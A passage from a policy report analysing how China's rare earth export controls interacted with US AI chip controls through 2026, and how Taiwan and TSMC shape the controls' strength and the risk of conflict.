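China still allowed these exports, but officials took weeks to process applications, and its magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift in Japan. Magnet shipments to the United States recovered from 46 tonnes in May to 353 in June, when American and Chinese negotiators reached a deal in London.

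The second round began on 29 September, when BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. On 9 October, China announced much wider controls, adding five elements (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium), processing equipment, some battery materials and industrial diamonds.

The controls also applied to goods made outside China. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain products, such as magnets, if controlled Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. The US foreign direct product rule similarly applies to chips made abroad.

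Chinese officials would have reviewed exports case by case for some uses, including making processors at 14 nanometres or below, making memory chips with at least 256 layers, building the tools for either, and developing AI with potential military uses. Those limits cover practically every leading chipmaker. Officials could have delayed a magnet for an etching machine in Taiwan because of the chips the machine would make, much as BIS delays etching machines for SMIC.

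Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff in response. He and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, and China suspended the October measures for a year, before most of them had taken effect. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) announced that China would also issue general licences for American users of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, and called this the "de facto removal" of every control China had imposed since 2023.

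That was an overstatement, because exporters still need case-by-case licences for the seven elements restricted in April 2025, Global Rift reports. Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 brought only a brief extension of the truce, according to CNA's *Five takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi in Washington* (2026). China's commerce ministry extended its suspension of the new rare earth controls to 10 January 2027 on 9 November, a day before it was due to lapse, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

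| Chinese measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| Licences for five more rare earths and some foreign-made goods (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on selling dual-use goods to 16 US organisations (April 2025) | Suspended for two months from 10 November; licences still needed |
| Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US (December 2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027; licences still needed |
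| Ban on exporting rare earth refining and magnet-making technology | In force |

The entry on the 16 organisations, from Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), shows that a suspension may change little in practice, because the ministry still decides each application and can delay its decision.

American officials suspect that China is still holding back magnet exports to the United States. China sent the United States 512 tonnes of magnets in August 2026, 13 percent less than a year earlier and 20 percent less than in July, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026). One weak month is little evidence, and the figure was still eleven times that of May 2025. But Hsiao (2026), in *China's magnet exports hit record highs*, found that China's total magnet exports reached a record in the first half of 2026 while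 shipments to the United States stayed restricted. Slow licensing is therefore a better explanation than a shortage of magnets. Japan has faced new restrictions since January and had no assurance of relief in November.

### Did rare earths soften US chip policy?

Since China's first controls, Washington has lifted, suspended or shelved several technology measures. Some are much more clearly connected to rare earths than others.

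| US concession | Evidence of a link to rare earths | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Curbs on chip-design software lifted (July 2025) | Strong: part of the London deal | Lost sales for American suppliers |
| H20 sales allowed again (July 2025) | Moderate: officials said so, after denying it | Nvidia's lobbying; competition with Huawei |
| Rule on subsidiaries suspended (November 2025) | Strong: a stated exchange | Complaints from exporters about the cost of checking ownership |
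| H200 sales allowed (December 2025) | Weak: mainly timing | Nvidia's lobbying; Huawei's progress; the 25 percent fee |
| Curbs on Chinese technology in the US shelved (by February 2026) | Moderate: unnamed officials tied them to the truce | Delays that began before the truce |

#### The rule on subsidiaries

The clearest case is the suspended rule on subsidiaries, which the law firm Wiley's *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal* describes as given "in return" for China's delay of its October controls. The White House published both commitments in the same document. When China extended its delay on 9 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the American suspension to the same end date, 10 January 2027, according to the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

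The suspension weakened the controls, but the rule had been in force for only about six weeks. Washington had also imposed curbs on chip-design software during the same dispute, and those too lasted about six weeks. In both cases, Washington reversed a new measure under Chinese pressure but kept the older controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools.

#### The H20

The H20 is harder to judge because American officials gave conflicting accounts. In June 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the London deal was not a "quid pro quo" and cited the H20 restriction as proof that the administration was being tough. A month later, when the restriction was about to be lifted, he called it "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick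 said "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets" in a Reuters interview reported by Malay Mail (2025).

Such statements from the people who made the deal are good evidence but not conclusive, because officials defending an unpopular reversal have a reason to present it as a trade for something the country badly needed. They also gave a different reason in the same week. Bessent argued that Huawei already had an equivalent chip, so a ban would only hurt Nvidia's sales. Lutnick told CNBC that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Fortune (2025) quotes his remark and concludes that Chinese pressure "likely played a role".

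Nvidia's influence also predates the bargain. In April 2025 the White House paused a plan to restrict the H20 after Nvidia promised new investment in American data centres, according to a source quoted by Michigan Public (2025). The restriction came days later anyway. Jensen Huang then met Trump shortly before the July reversal.

Some critics thought Washington had received nothing in return. Senator Shaheen (2025), a Democrat, complained to Lutnick that the administration had granted one of Beijing's top demands without securing concessions on critical minerals. This criticism seems too strong, since magnet shipments had risen sharply in June. But China's later reluctance to allow H20 imports suggests that the chip mattered less to Beijing than Washington had assumed. Most plausibly, several officials already wanted to resume sales, and the rare earth talks gave them a reason to do so in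 July.

The deal may have done more damage as a precedent. Washington had traditionally kept national security controls out of trade talks. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official quoted by Export Compliance Daily, said that China had sought for over 40 years to make them negotiable and had "finally succeeded". He also asked why allies should restrict their own sales of chipmaking equipment if Washington might trade its restrictions away. The Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) objected that BIS had justified the H20 restriction on security grounds in April, only three months before. A deal over magnets would not make those grounds any less valid.

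#### The H200

The link is weakest for the H200, the larger concession. Trump allowed its sale about five weeks after the truce, but the White House's list of American commitments does not mention chips. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (2026) notes the sequence but does not establish that the truce led to the decision.

Huawei's progress is a better-documented explanation for the decision to allow H200 sales. According to press reports quoted in a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025), White House officials had concluded that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as a comparable Nvidia Blackwell system. They also considered estimates of how many Ascend chips Huawei could make. The comparison overstated Huawei's ability, since its system needs far more chips, but it could still have persuaded officials that refusing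 to sell was pointless. They may also have wanted to keep relations calm. Nobody has produced evidence that China demanded the H200 in exchange for rare earths, and such a demand is unlikely given Beijing's decision to keep most of the chips in Hong Kong.

#### Measures that never appeared

US restraint on export controls is hard to document because rules that are never published leave few records. Asia Times reported that in July 2025 the White House told the Commerce Department to avoid "aggressive" export controls in order to ease trade talks. Those talks also covered tariffs, fentanyl and soybeans, so the order cannot be attributed to rare earths alone.

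By February 2026 the administration had also shelved a ban on China Telecom's American operations and restrictions on Chinese equipment in American data centres, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs*. After the truce, managers told staff in the office responsible for the measures to "focus on Iran and Russia". Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, said that China's willingness to use its rare earth leverage "ties the president's hands". But two of Reuters' sources said that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had been slow to act on the measures through much of 2025. The measures concerned Chinese technology inside the United States, so they are only indirect evidence about chip exports.

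Weak enforcement is even less reliable as evidence. Insiders told CBS News that smuggling cases "died inside Commerce" (*Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, 2026). If the insiders are right, officials may have been protecting the truce, but they may equally have been protecting Nvidia or avoiding a fight with their superiors.

### The November rule as a test

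According to Bloomberg's reporting in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026), the truce rested on an unwritten bargain that Washington would hold off on new technology curbs and China would keep critical minerals flowing. The rule on rented chips, which BIS issued on 16 November 2026, broke that bargain a week after both sides had extended their suspensions.

China's foreign ministry said the rule ran counter to "common understandings" between the two governments (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington enforced the rule (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026). Beijing could retaliate simply by letting its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony expire on 27 November.

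Instead, on 24 November it extended the suspension by two months. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) describes this as an effort to avoid escalation. Xi had given Trump an unusually warm welcome in Shenzhen the week before, but the summit brought no new agreement on rare earths or technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

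The rule is the best evidence against the claim that rare earths now determine American chip policy. It threatened China's largest single source of computing power, and Washington issued it when the October controls could have returned within weeks. The people responsible understood the risk, since Bessent, whose department helped write the rule, also leads the trade talks with China.

Domestic politics probably mattered more than the Chinese threat. The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026) reported that the scandal over Jensen Huang had strengthened calls in Congress for tougher controls. A BIS rule would show that the administration was acting too.

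But Washington could also use the rule in bargaining. The Straits Times notes that Trump often threatens or imposes technology measures on Beijing before meeting Xi. Washington could quietly make a concession by approving more licences under the rule without changing its text. A rise in approvals for Chinese tenants just after a rise in magnet shipments would be better evidence of a bargain than a summit announcement.

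Beijing may have held back for several reasons. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) that Chinese officials blame divisions within the administration for the latest curbs and see Trump as their best hope of stopping more. A mineral ban would have undercut him. China may also have wanted to save its strongest measure for a harsher US move, such as a ban on servicing China's chipmaking tools. Each use also gives foreign buyers another reason to find other suppliers.

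### What limits the leverage

The fear of a cut-off should lead Washington to make a concession only if

*q* × *L* × *T* > *C*

Here *q* is how much the concession lowers the probability of a cut-off, *L* is the monthly loss during one, *T* is the number of months before other supplies arrive, and *C* is the cost of the concession. To use invented values, if *q* is 20 percentage points, *L* is $10 billion and *T* is 12 months, a concession is worth making if it costs less than $24 billion. A stockpile that covered half of those months would reduce the limit to $12 billion. *C* is hard to express in dollars when the concession is computing power for a rival's army, but the formula shows which preparations would weaken China's position.

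**Stockpiles** work fastest. Manufacturers often hold only weeks' worth of magnets, which is why factories stopped so soon in 2025. At July 2026's rate of about 640 tonnes a month, the United States would need roughly 3,800 tonnes to replace six months of direct magnet imports from China. At $100 per kilogram, that would cost $380 million, a small sum compared with the damage from idle car plants. But magnets come in thousands of shapes and grades, and many enter the country inside finished motors. A government would therefore do better to store refined dysprosium and terbium, though these help only if there are magnet factories outside China to use them. In February 2026 Trump announced a mineral stockpile worth about $12 billion, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

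New plants take years to build. MP Materials, which owns Mountain Pass, agreed with the Defense Department in July 2025 to build a magnet factory that would start up in 2028 and bring the company's capacity to 10,000 tonnes a year, more than the 7,700 tonnes a year implied by the July import figure. The department also guaranteed a minimum price for the company's neodymium and praseodymium, because Chinese producers could otherwise bankrupt a new rival by selling cheaply. Dysprosium and terbium are harder to source outside China. The Australian company Lynas began separating both in Malaysia in 2025, but in small quantities.

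Japan's experience suggests some caution about such dates. China cut Japan's rare earth supplies in 2010 during a dispute over islands, and Japan then financed Lynas, built up stocks and redesigned products. More than a decade later, Japan still got about 60 percent of its rare earths from China, down from about 90 percent. China's ban on exporting refining technology will slow newcomers further. It looks optimistic to expect most American users to have a supply chain free of Chinese heavy rare earths before 2030.

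How easily manufacturers can replace rare earths depends on the use. Carmakers can build motors without permanent magnets, and magnet makers can use less dysprosium by concentrating it in the parts of the magnet that heat damages most. Chip toolmakers have fewer options, since a weaker magnet would have to be larger and heavier to do the same job, and a new chamber coating needs months of testing before a factory will risk using it with its wafers. Yttrium prices in Europe rose more than tenfold in 2025, a sign that many buyers had no ready alternative.

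China's controls leak, much as America's do. After China banned antimony sales to the United States in December 2024, Reuters found that the US imported more antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico in five months than in almost the previous three years combined. Neither country mines much antimony, so much of the imported material had probably come from China. Beijing has since started a campaign against mineral smuggling, and *Rules-based critical mineral export oversight enhanced* (China Daily, 2026) quotes experts who describe tighter oversight of the whole supply chain. Smuggling suits powders better than custom-made magnets, whose buyers need regular deliveries and test certificates.

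The **cost to Chinese exporters** has been small so far. China earned $308 million from exports of rare earth ores and metals in the first half of 2026, 61.1 percent more than a year earlier, even though the tonnage fell by 6.4 percent, according to ANI's *China Rare Earth Export Value Jumps 61.1% in H1 2026* (2026). The average price per tonne therefore rose by

1.611 / 0.936 − 1 ≈ 72 percent

Some of that rise may reflect a shift toward more expensive elements, and the figures exclude finished magnets. But the sums are so small that Beijing can easily give up this trade, which its customers depend on. The serious cost to China would come later, if high prices fund foreign refineries that stay open after the dispute ends. Prices also soared after 2010 but then collapsed, and several new ventures failed. The American price guarantee is meant to prevent a repeat.

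### Who could replace the other's goods sooner

| Goods withheld | When the shortage hurts | When replacements might arrive |
|---|---|---|
| High-temperature magnets | Weeks to months | Partly from 2028; most uses after 2030 |
| Gallium, germanium and antimony | Months | A few years, largely from existing smelters |
| Nvidia's AI chips | Gradually, as rivals add more | Well after 2028 |
| EUV lithography machines | Gradually, as older methods reach their limits | First working chips perhaps around 2030; volume production later |

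The United States could probably replace most Chinese rare earths before China could replace Nvidia. Refining and magnet-making are difficult, but Western and Japanese companies already know how to do both and mainly need customers, permits and prices high enough to stay in business. China's chip industry has further to go. Epoch AI forecast that Huawei's output in 2028 with Chinese memory would be about a hundredth of Nvidia's. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine, but people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for working chips.

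However, China's controls do damage much faster than American chip controls. A car plant has to stop production when it runs out of magnets, but an AI developer cut off from new chips can keep using the ones it has. If American computing power doubles every six months and China's stays the same, China's computing power relative to America's falls by half in six months and by three-quarters in a year. That would seriously hurt China's ability to compete in building better models, but it wouldn't close factories or put people out of work. Beijing therefore has the advantage in a confrontation that lasts months, but Washington has it if the confrontation lasts years.

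Washington gains from a long truce, even if it has to accept slow magnet deliveries, because each month gives American and allied companies time to build plants that weaken China's position. The truce also gives Chinese chipmakers time, but the gap in chips is closing much more slowly than the gap in rare earths. Beijing has good reason to offer extensions of only two months at a time, which leave investors in new refineries unsure whether the shortage will last and keep the October controls ready for use. Both sides' main suspensions end on 10 January 2027, at least a year before the new MP Materials factory is due to start up.

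## Taiwan: the factories both sides depend on

Most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, a self-governing democracy that China claims as its own territory and has not ruled out taking by force. This concentration helps the controls, because nearly every chip they cover starts out in one place friendly to the United States. It also means a war or blockade there would cut American AI companies off from most of their new chips.

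### Why one company makes most AI chips

Morris Chang founded TSMC in 1987 to make chips only for other companies. Since it sold no chips of its own, designers could hand over their plans without helping a competitor. Orders from Apple and other phone companies paid for each new manufacturing process. TSMC's engineers learned to reduce defects by making millions of small phone chips before customers with larger chips arrived.

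Because AI dies are large, even a modest lead in manufacturing quality is very valuable. By the yield formula used earlier for Huawei, an 800-square-millimetre die has a yield of about 45 percent with 0.1 defects per square centimetre, but only 20 percent with 0.2. A rival with the higher defect rate would get less than half as many good dies from each wafer. Samsung and Intel can both make advanced processors, but an AI chip designer takes a considerable risk by moving to either.

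TSMC had a record 72.5 percent of the world's foundry market in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Samsung had 5.9 percent and China's SMIC 5.4 percent (蘇, *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, 2026). These shares understate TSMC's position in AI because they include simpler chips that many foundries can make. The 3- and 5-nanometre processes behind Nvidia's recent chips brought in 61 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter (박, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*, 2026). Its gross margin was 66.4 percent, which suggests its customers have few alternatives.

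TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging that joins AI dies to high-bandwidth memory. This work is even more concentrated in Taiwan than wafer production, because TSMC's American site makes wafers but cannot yet package them. When Nvidia presented the first Blackwell wafer from Arizona in October 2025, its dies still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes how the company is turning sugarcane fields around Taibao, a town of about 40,000 people, into one of the world's largest packaging centres.

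### Chipmaking in the United States

TSMC chose Phoenix, Arizona, for its first advanced American site in 2020. It planned to spend $12 billion there and now plans to spend $265 billion. After a ceremony on 4 December 2026, *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026) reported a new total of $365 billion, the figure Trump gave, but TSMC told Reuters it had added nothing to the $265 billion.

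| Arizona plant | Process | Progress | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First factory | 4 nm | Running | Since late 2024 |
| Second factory | 3 nm | Building finished in 2025 | Second half of 2027 |
| Third factory | 2 nm and its successor, A16 | Equipment due in September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Fifth factory | Not announced | Construction began on 4 December 2026 | No public date |
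| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction | Planned opening by 2029 |

The dates come from *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (GeekRadar, 2026), except those for the third factory's equipment (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*) and the packaging plant's opening (Brown, 2026, *TSMC Unveils New A13 Process Node and CoWoS Roadmap*). Once its building is finished, the second factory needs about two years for engineers to install the machines, raise the yield and let customers test their designs. The first factory took roughly three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production. At that pace, the fifth would reach volume production in mid-2030.

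In July TSMC announced four more Arizona factories, which would bring the total there to ten, plus two packaging plants and a research centre, according to the Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026). The City of Phoenix expects Arizona to have about 30 percent of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and below once the announced factories are complete. Most of the rest would presumably be in Taiwan, so even a finished Arizona site would leave American companies badly exposed to any disruption there.

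Other factories in the United States offer a partial backup. Intel makes processors in Arizona on its own advanced process, and the US government took a stake of about 10 percent in the company in 2025. Samsung is building a plant in Texas that will make AI chips for Tesla. But engineers have to adapt a TSMC design to either company's process and test it again, which usually takes a year or more.

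### Why the controls depend on Taiwan

The foreign direct product rule gives Washington a legal claim over chips made in Taiwan, but American officers can't open boxes or arrest anyone there. Taiwan also has no extradition treaty with the United States. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *AI Chip Smuggling*, points out that most American chip companies make and ship their products through Taiwan and intermediaries in Southeast Asia, and that diversion can happen at each stage.

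Washington has much more leverage over TSMC than over companies further down the supply chain. TSMC needs American software, tools and customers, so it stopped affected Chinese orders within days of the November 2026 rule without waiting for a Taiwanese law. A small trading company that resells finished servers has far less to lose. To stop that company, Washington needs the help of Taiwan's customs officers and prosecutors, who need an offence under Taiwanese law to charge it with.

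### Taiwan's own controls

In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of foreign organisations that exporters may not supply without government approval. But Taiwan did not treat unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime in themselves, according to *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Sending Nvidia servers to Huawei without approval would break Taiwanese law, but sending them to an unlisted Chinese start-up might not. In that case, officials could warn the seller about American rules, and prosecutors could look for another offence.

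The Keelung case began in May 2026, when Taiwanese authorities made their first known arrests of suspected chip smugglers, for falsifying documents. In August, prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, 74 B300 servers reached China, 50 through Indonesia, eight through Japan and Hong Kong, and 16 directly. Another 56 never left Taiwan. The direct shipments suggest that smugglers did not always need a transit country to get past Taiwanese customs.

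Prosecutors call the Nvidia manager a "key figure" who authorised the release of the chips, and want the maximum five-year sentence for him and three others. This allegation goes further than those in the Super Micro case, where American prosecutors have accused no one at Nvidia. If the court accepts it, Nvidia will find it harder to blame diversion entirely on distant customers. Nvidia says it will work with the authorities to resolve the allegations. Super Micro says its cooperation led to the arrests of its two former employees.

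Taiwan plans to add AI servers and advanced chips to its control list. Economy minister Kung Ming-hsin said some of the rules would match American ones because of commitments in a trade agreement with Washington, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. Smugglers could then face up to five years in prison and a fine of around $92,500. The fine is less than the cost of three chips at Megaspeed's average import price, and the prison term is no longer than the one prosecutors already want in Keelung. The main benefit would be that prosecutors would no longer have to prove forgery.

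Kung gave Bloomberg no starting date in October. *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reports that in November the ministry was planning to align its rules with the foreign direct product rule. A researcher quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) recommends checking organisations that Washington listed before 2022, where Taiwan's list has gaps, but not adopting every American listing automatically.

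Taiwan also limits how quickly TSMC can move its best technology abroad. Officials described the limit as one generation behind the newest process in Taiwan and later, in November 2025, as two. TSMC began making 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan in late 2025, so a 3-nanometre factory that opens in Arizona in 2027 will meet the two-generation limit only if TSMC has by then introduced another process that counts as a new generation. The limit protects trade secrets, but it also keeps American customers dependent on Taiwan.

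Taiwan's government has itself been wary of using chips as leverage. It restricted chip exports to South Africa in 2025, in a dispute over the location of Taiwan's office there, but reversed the decision two days later.

### Do the chips protect Taiwan?

The journalist Craig Addison popularised the idea of a "silicon shield" in a 2001 book, and Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, used the phrase in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021. Taiwan's chip factories are supposed to protect it because China and the United States both need them, so China will not attack them and the United States will defend them.

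Chip controls weaken China's reason for restraint, because they reduce what it gets from Taiwan's factories. The United States also has less reason to defend the island if chips are made in America. Some opposition politicians in Taiwan have accused the government of giving TSMC away to please Trump. Commerce Secretary Lutnick argued the opposite in September 2025, saying Washington could hardly protect Taiwan if it depended on the island for almost all of its chips. He proposed that the United States and Taiwan each make half of the chips America needs, but Taiwan's government rejected the idea.

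Lutnick has a point about a long blockade. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel. Liquefied natural gas generates about half of its electricity, and its stocks of the gas last less than two weeks. If American companies had no other source of chips, Washington would be under great pressure to settle quickly on Beijing's terms. But if the United States needed nothing from Taiwan, it might not come to the island's aid, so to accept the proposal, Taiwan would have to trust that American interests there go beyond chips.

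The trade deal announced in January 2026 pushes production towards the United States. It includes $250 billion of direct investment by Taiwanese companies and another $250 billion to bring in other parts of the supply chain, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). In return, Washington cut its tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15 percent. Taiwan has promised to tighten its chip controls and to help build factories that could make the island less important to the United States, its main protector.

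### Do the controls make war more likely?

#### China has less to lose

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter *Stratechery*, argued in 2025 that cutting China off from TSMC gives Beijing less to lose if TSMC is destroyed, and makes destroying it more attractive because the United States would lose far more. He would let China buy the chips but restrict its access to the equipment for making them. Similar reasoning applies to a 2021 proposal by the scholars Jared McKinney and Peter Harris that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invades, since the threat deters Beijing only if China uses what the plants make.

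Thompson's argument assumes that China no longer gets much from Taiwan. That was only partly true before November 2026, because TSMC still made phone and car chips for Chinese designers, including a 3-nanometre phone processor for Xiaomi. The November rule strengthened the argument by cutting off many of those customers too.

#### China may act before it falls further behind

Hal Brands and Michael Beckley argue in *Danger Zone* (2022) that a rising power is most dangerous when it expects to decline. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that countries expecting to lose access to vital goods are more likely to fight, as Japan did after the American oil embargo of 1941.

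The argument applies to chips only if Chinese leaders consider an American lead in AI close to decisive and attacking Taiwan would do something about that lead. Beijing's behaviour gives little support to the first premise, since a government that feared falling hopelessly behind is unlikely to have left 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Chinese developers can also go on using the chips they have, whereas Japan's navy was running out of oil in 1941.

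An attack on Taiwan would stop the gap from widening but would not close it for years. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 1.8 million H100 equivalents at home, not counting the chips it rents abroad and would probably lose in a war. If Huawei added 1 million a year, the total would reach 4.8 million after three years. A nine-to-one American advantage over China's present total, including rented chips, implies that the United States has about 25 million. Even if it added none, it would then still be ahead by about five to one.

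Sabotage would be an easier way to slow a rival's AI development than invading Taiwan. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state that feared a rival's AI project would try to disable it, for instance by cyberattack. If they are right, the fear of falling behind is more likely to lead to attacks on data centres than to an invasion of Taiwan.

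#### War would destroy the factories

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that "nobody can control TSMC by force". The factories need constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States for chemicals, spare parts and software, and would stop working without it. ASML can also disable its machines remotely, according to a 2024 Bloomberg report.

Liu argues convincingly against the idea that China would invade to capture the factories. Thompson, however, worries that China might be content to see them destroyed. Rebutting that requires Liu's other premise, that the war would cost China far more than the chips are worth. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war would reduce China's output by 16.7 percent in the first year, or roughly $3 trillion.

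#### Reunification matters more than chips

David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations (not the Trump adviser of the same name) argued in 2023 that China's reliance on Taiwanese chips was unlikely to decide whether Xi Jinping went to war, and that political aims would matter much more.

China's conflict with Taiwan began decades before TSMC existed. Chinese forces shelled islands held by Taiwan in 1954 and 1958. China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 authorises force if Taiwan secedes or if peaceful reunification becomes impossible, and does not mention technology. But a government with a fixed goal still has to choose when to act, and what it stands to lose can affect the timing.

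#### A comparison of the costs

Suppose Beijing chooses between attacking and waiting. An attack is worthwhile, by its own reckoning, if

*pV* + *G* > *W* + *F*

*p* is the chance of success, *V* is the value Chinese leaders place on ruling Taiwan, *G* is the harm from an AI gap that an attack would prevent, *W* is the cost of the war apart from chips, and *F* is the value of the chips China would otherwise keep getting from Taiwan. Nobody can put a reliable dollar figure on *V*, so the table shows how large *pV* would have to be. It uses Bloomberg's $3 trillion as the total cost without controls and assumes, for illustration, that chips account for $0.3 trillion of it.

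| Assumption | *pV* needed for an attack |
|---|---|
| No chip controls | $3.0 trillion |
| Controls cut *F* to $0.1 trillion | $2.8 trillion |
| Controls also create a *G* of $0.5 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
| Chinese leaders see the AI gap as nearly decisive, with a *G* of $2.5 trillion | $0.3 trillion |

Thompson is right about the direction of the effect, but with these numbers the effect lowers the threshold by only about 7 percent, which would matter if Beijing were already close to attacking. The argument about falling behind can change the answer completely, but only if Chinese leaders believe a very strong claim about AI. Liu's case depends on *W* being large compared with everything to do with chips. If *V* is large enough, as Sacks's argument suggests it may be, Beijing's decision depends mostly on *p* and *W*, which are military and economic questions.

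The controls could also make an attack less likely by holding back China's armed forces. If *V* were $6 trillion and the controls reduced *p* from 45 to 40 percent, *pV* would fall by $0.3 trillion, more than the loss of *F* in the table. This benefit is doubtful in the short run, since small military users can get the chips they need despite the controls.

Chips matter more to a decision to blockade Taiwan. Bloomberg estimated that a blockade would cost China 8.9 percent of output, or about $1.6 trillion, so a $0.2 trillion change in *F* would be an eighth of the total. A blockade could also stop TSMC's exports without destroying its factories, and Beijing could lift it if the response was worse than expected. The controls probably raise the risk slightly, mainly the risk of a blockade, but weapons, alliances and politics in Taiwan are likely to matter much more.

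Arms sales make an attack less attractive by lowering *p* and raising *W*. In December 2025 Washington announced more than $11 billion of weapons for Taiwan, including rocket launchers, howitzers and drones. With *V* at $6 trillion, cutting *p* by one percentage point would reduce *pV* by $60 billion, over five times the price of the package. China responded with sanctions on American defence companies and two days of military exercises in which its forces practised blockading Taiwan's ports. In February 2026 Xi asked Trump to handle such sales with "prudence". If Washington delayed weapons to keep trade talks calm while tightening chip controls, it would give up the cheaper form of deterrence and still add to China's grievances.

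### How Taiwan limits severity

Losing the factories would reduce new American supply far more than China's. Nvidia's 2026 output has about 26 times the computing power of Huawei's, but nearly all of it depends on TSMC, while Huawei's future production will rely on SMIC. A long stoppage in Taiwan could leave China producing as many new AI chips as the United States, or more, until American factories caught up.

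If Nvidia had nothing to sell, lifting the controls would bring China hardly any more chips. The controls' severity would therefore fall close to zero, even though Chinese companies would be worse off than before.

The danger of such a crisis gives Washington a reason not to press too hard. It might hesitate to demand that Taiwan stop making every kind of chip for China, because that would remove most of what Beijing still gets from the island. But it is hard to find a measure that Washington has dropped for this reason. The suspended rule on subsidiaries was clearly linked to rare earths, while no concession has a comparable link to Taiwan. The November rule went ahead even though it reduced the business that gives China a stake in TSMC.

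The evidence better supports the view that Taiwan is the controls' main strength. A decision by one company, TSMC, stopped Chinese designers' advanced orders almost at once. If ten countries made advanced AI chips, Washington would have to persuade all ten to refuse Chinese orders, and any one of them could profit by accepting. But relying on a single company also means its mistakes can do more damage. The dies TSMC made for Sophgo may have given Huawei as much computing power as years of smuggling.

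Chip plants in Arizona should gradually relieve the pressure on Washington, but not before the end of the decade. Until then, a blockade would do the most damage to American AI, and fear of falling behind would give Beijing the most reason to try one. Stockpiling finished AI chips would help little, because they become outdated within a few years. Washington could reduce the risk sooner by speeding up packaging in Arizona, since advanced wafers made there before 2029 are of little use in a crisis if only plants in Taiwan can finish the chips.
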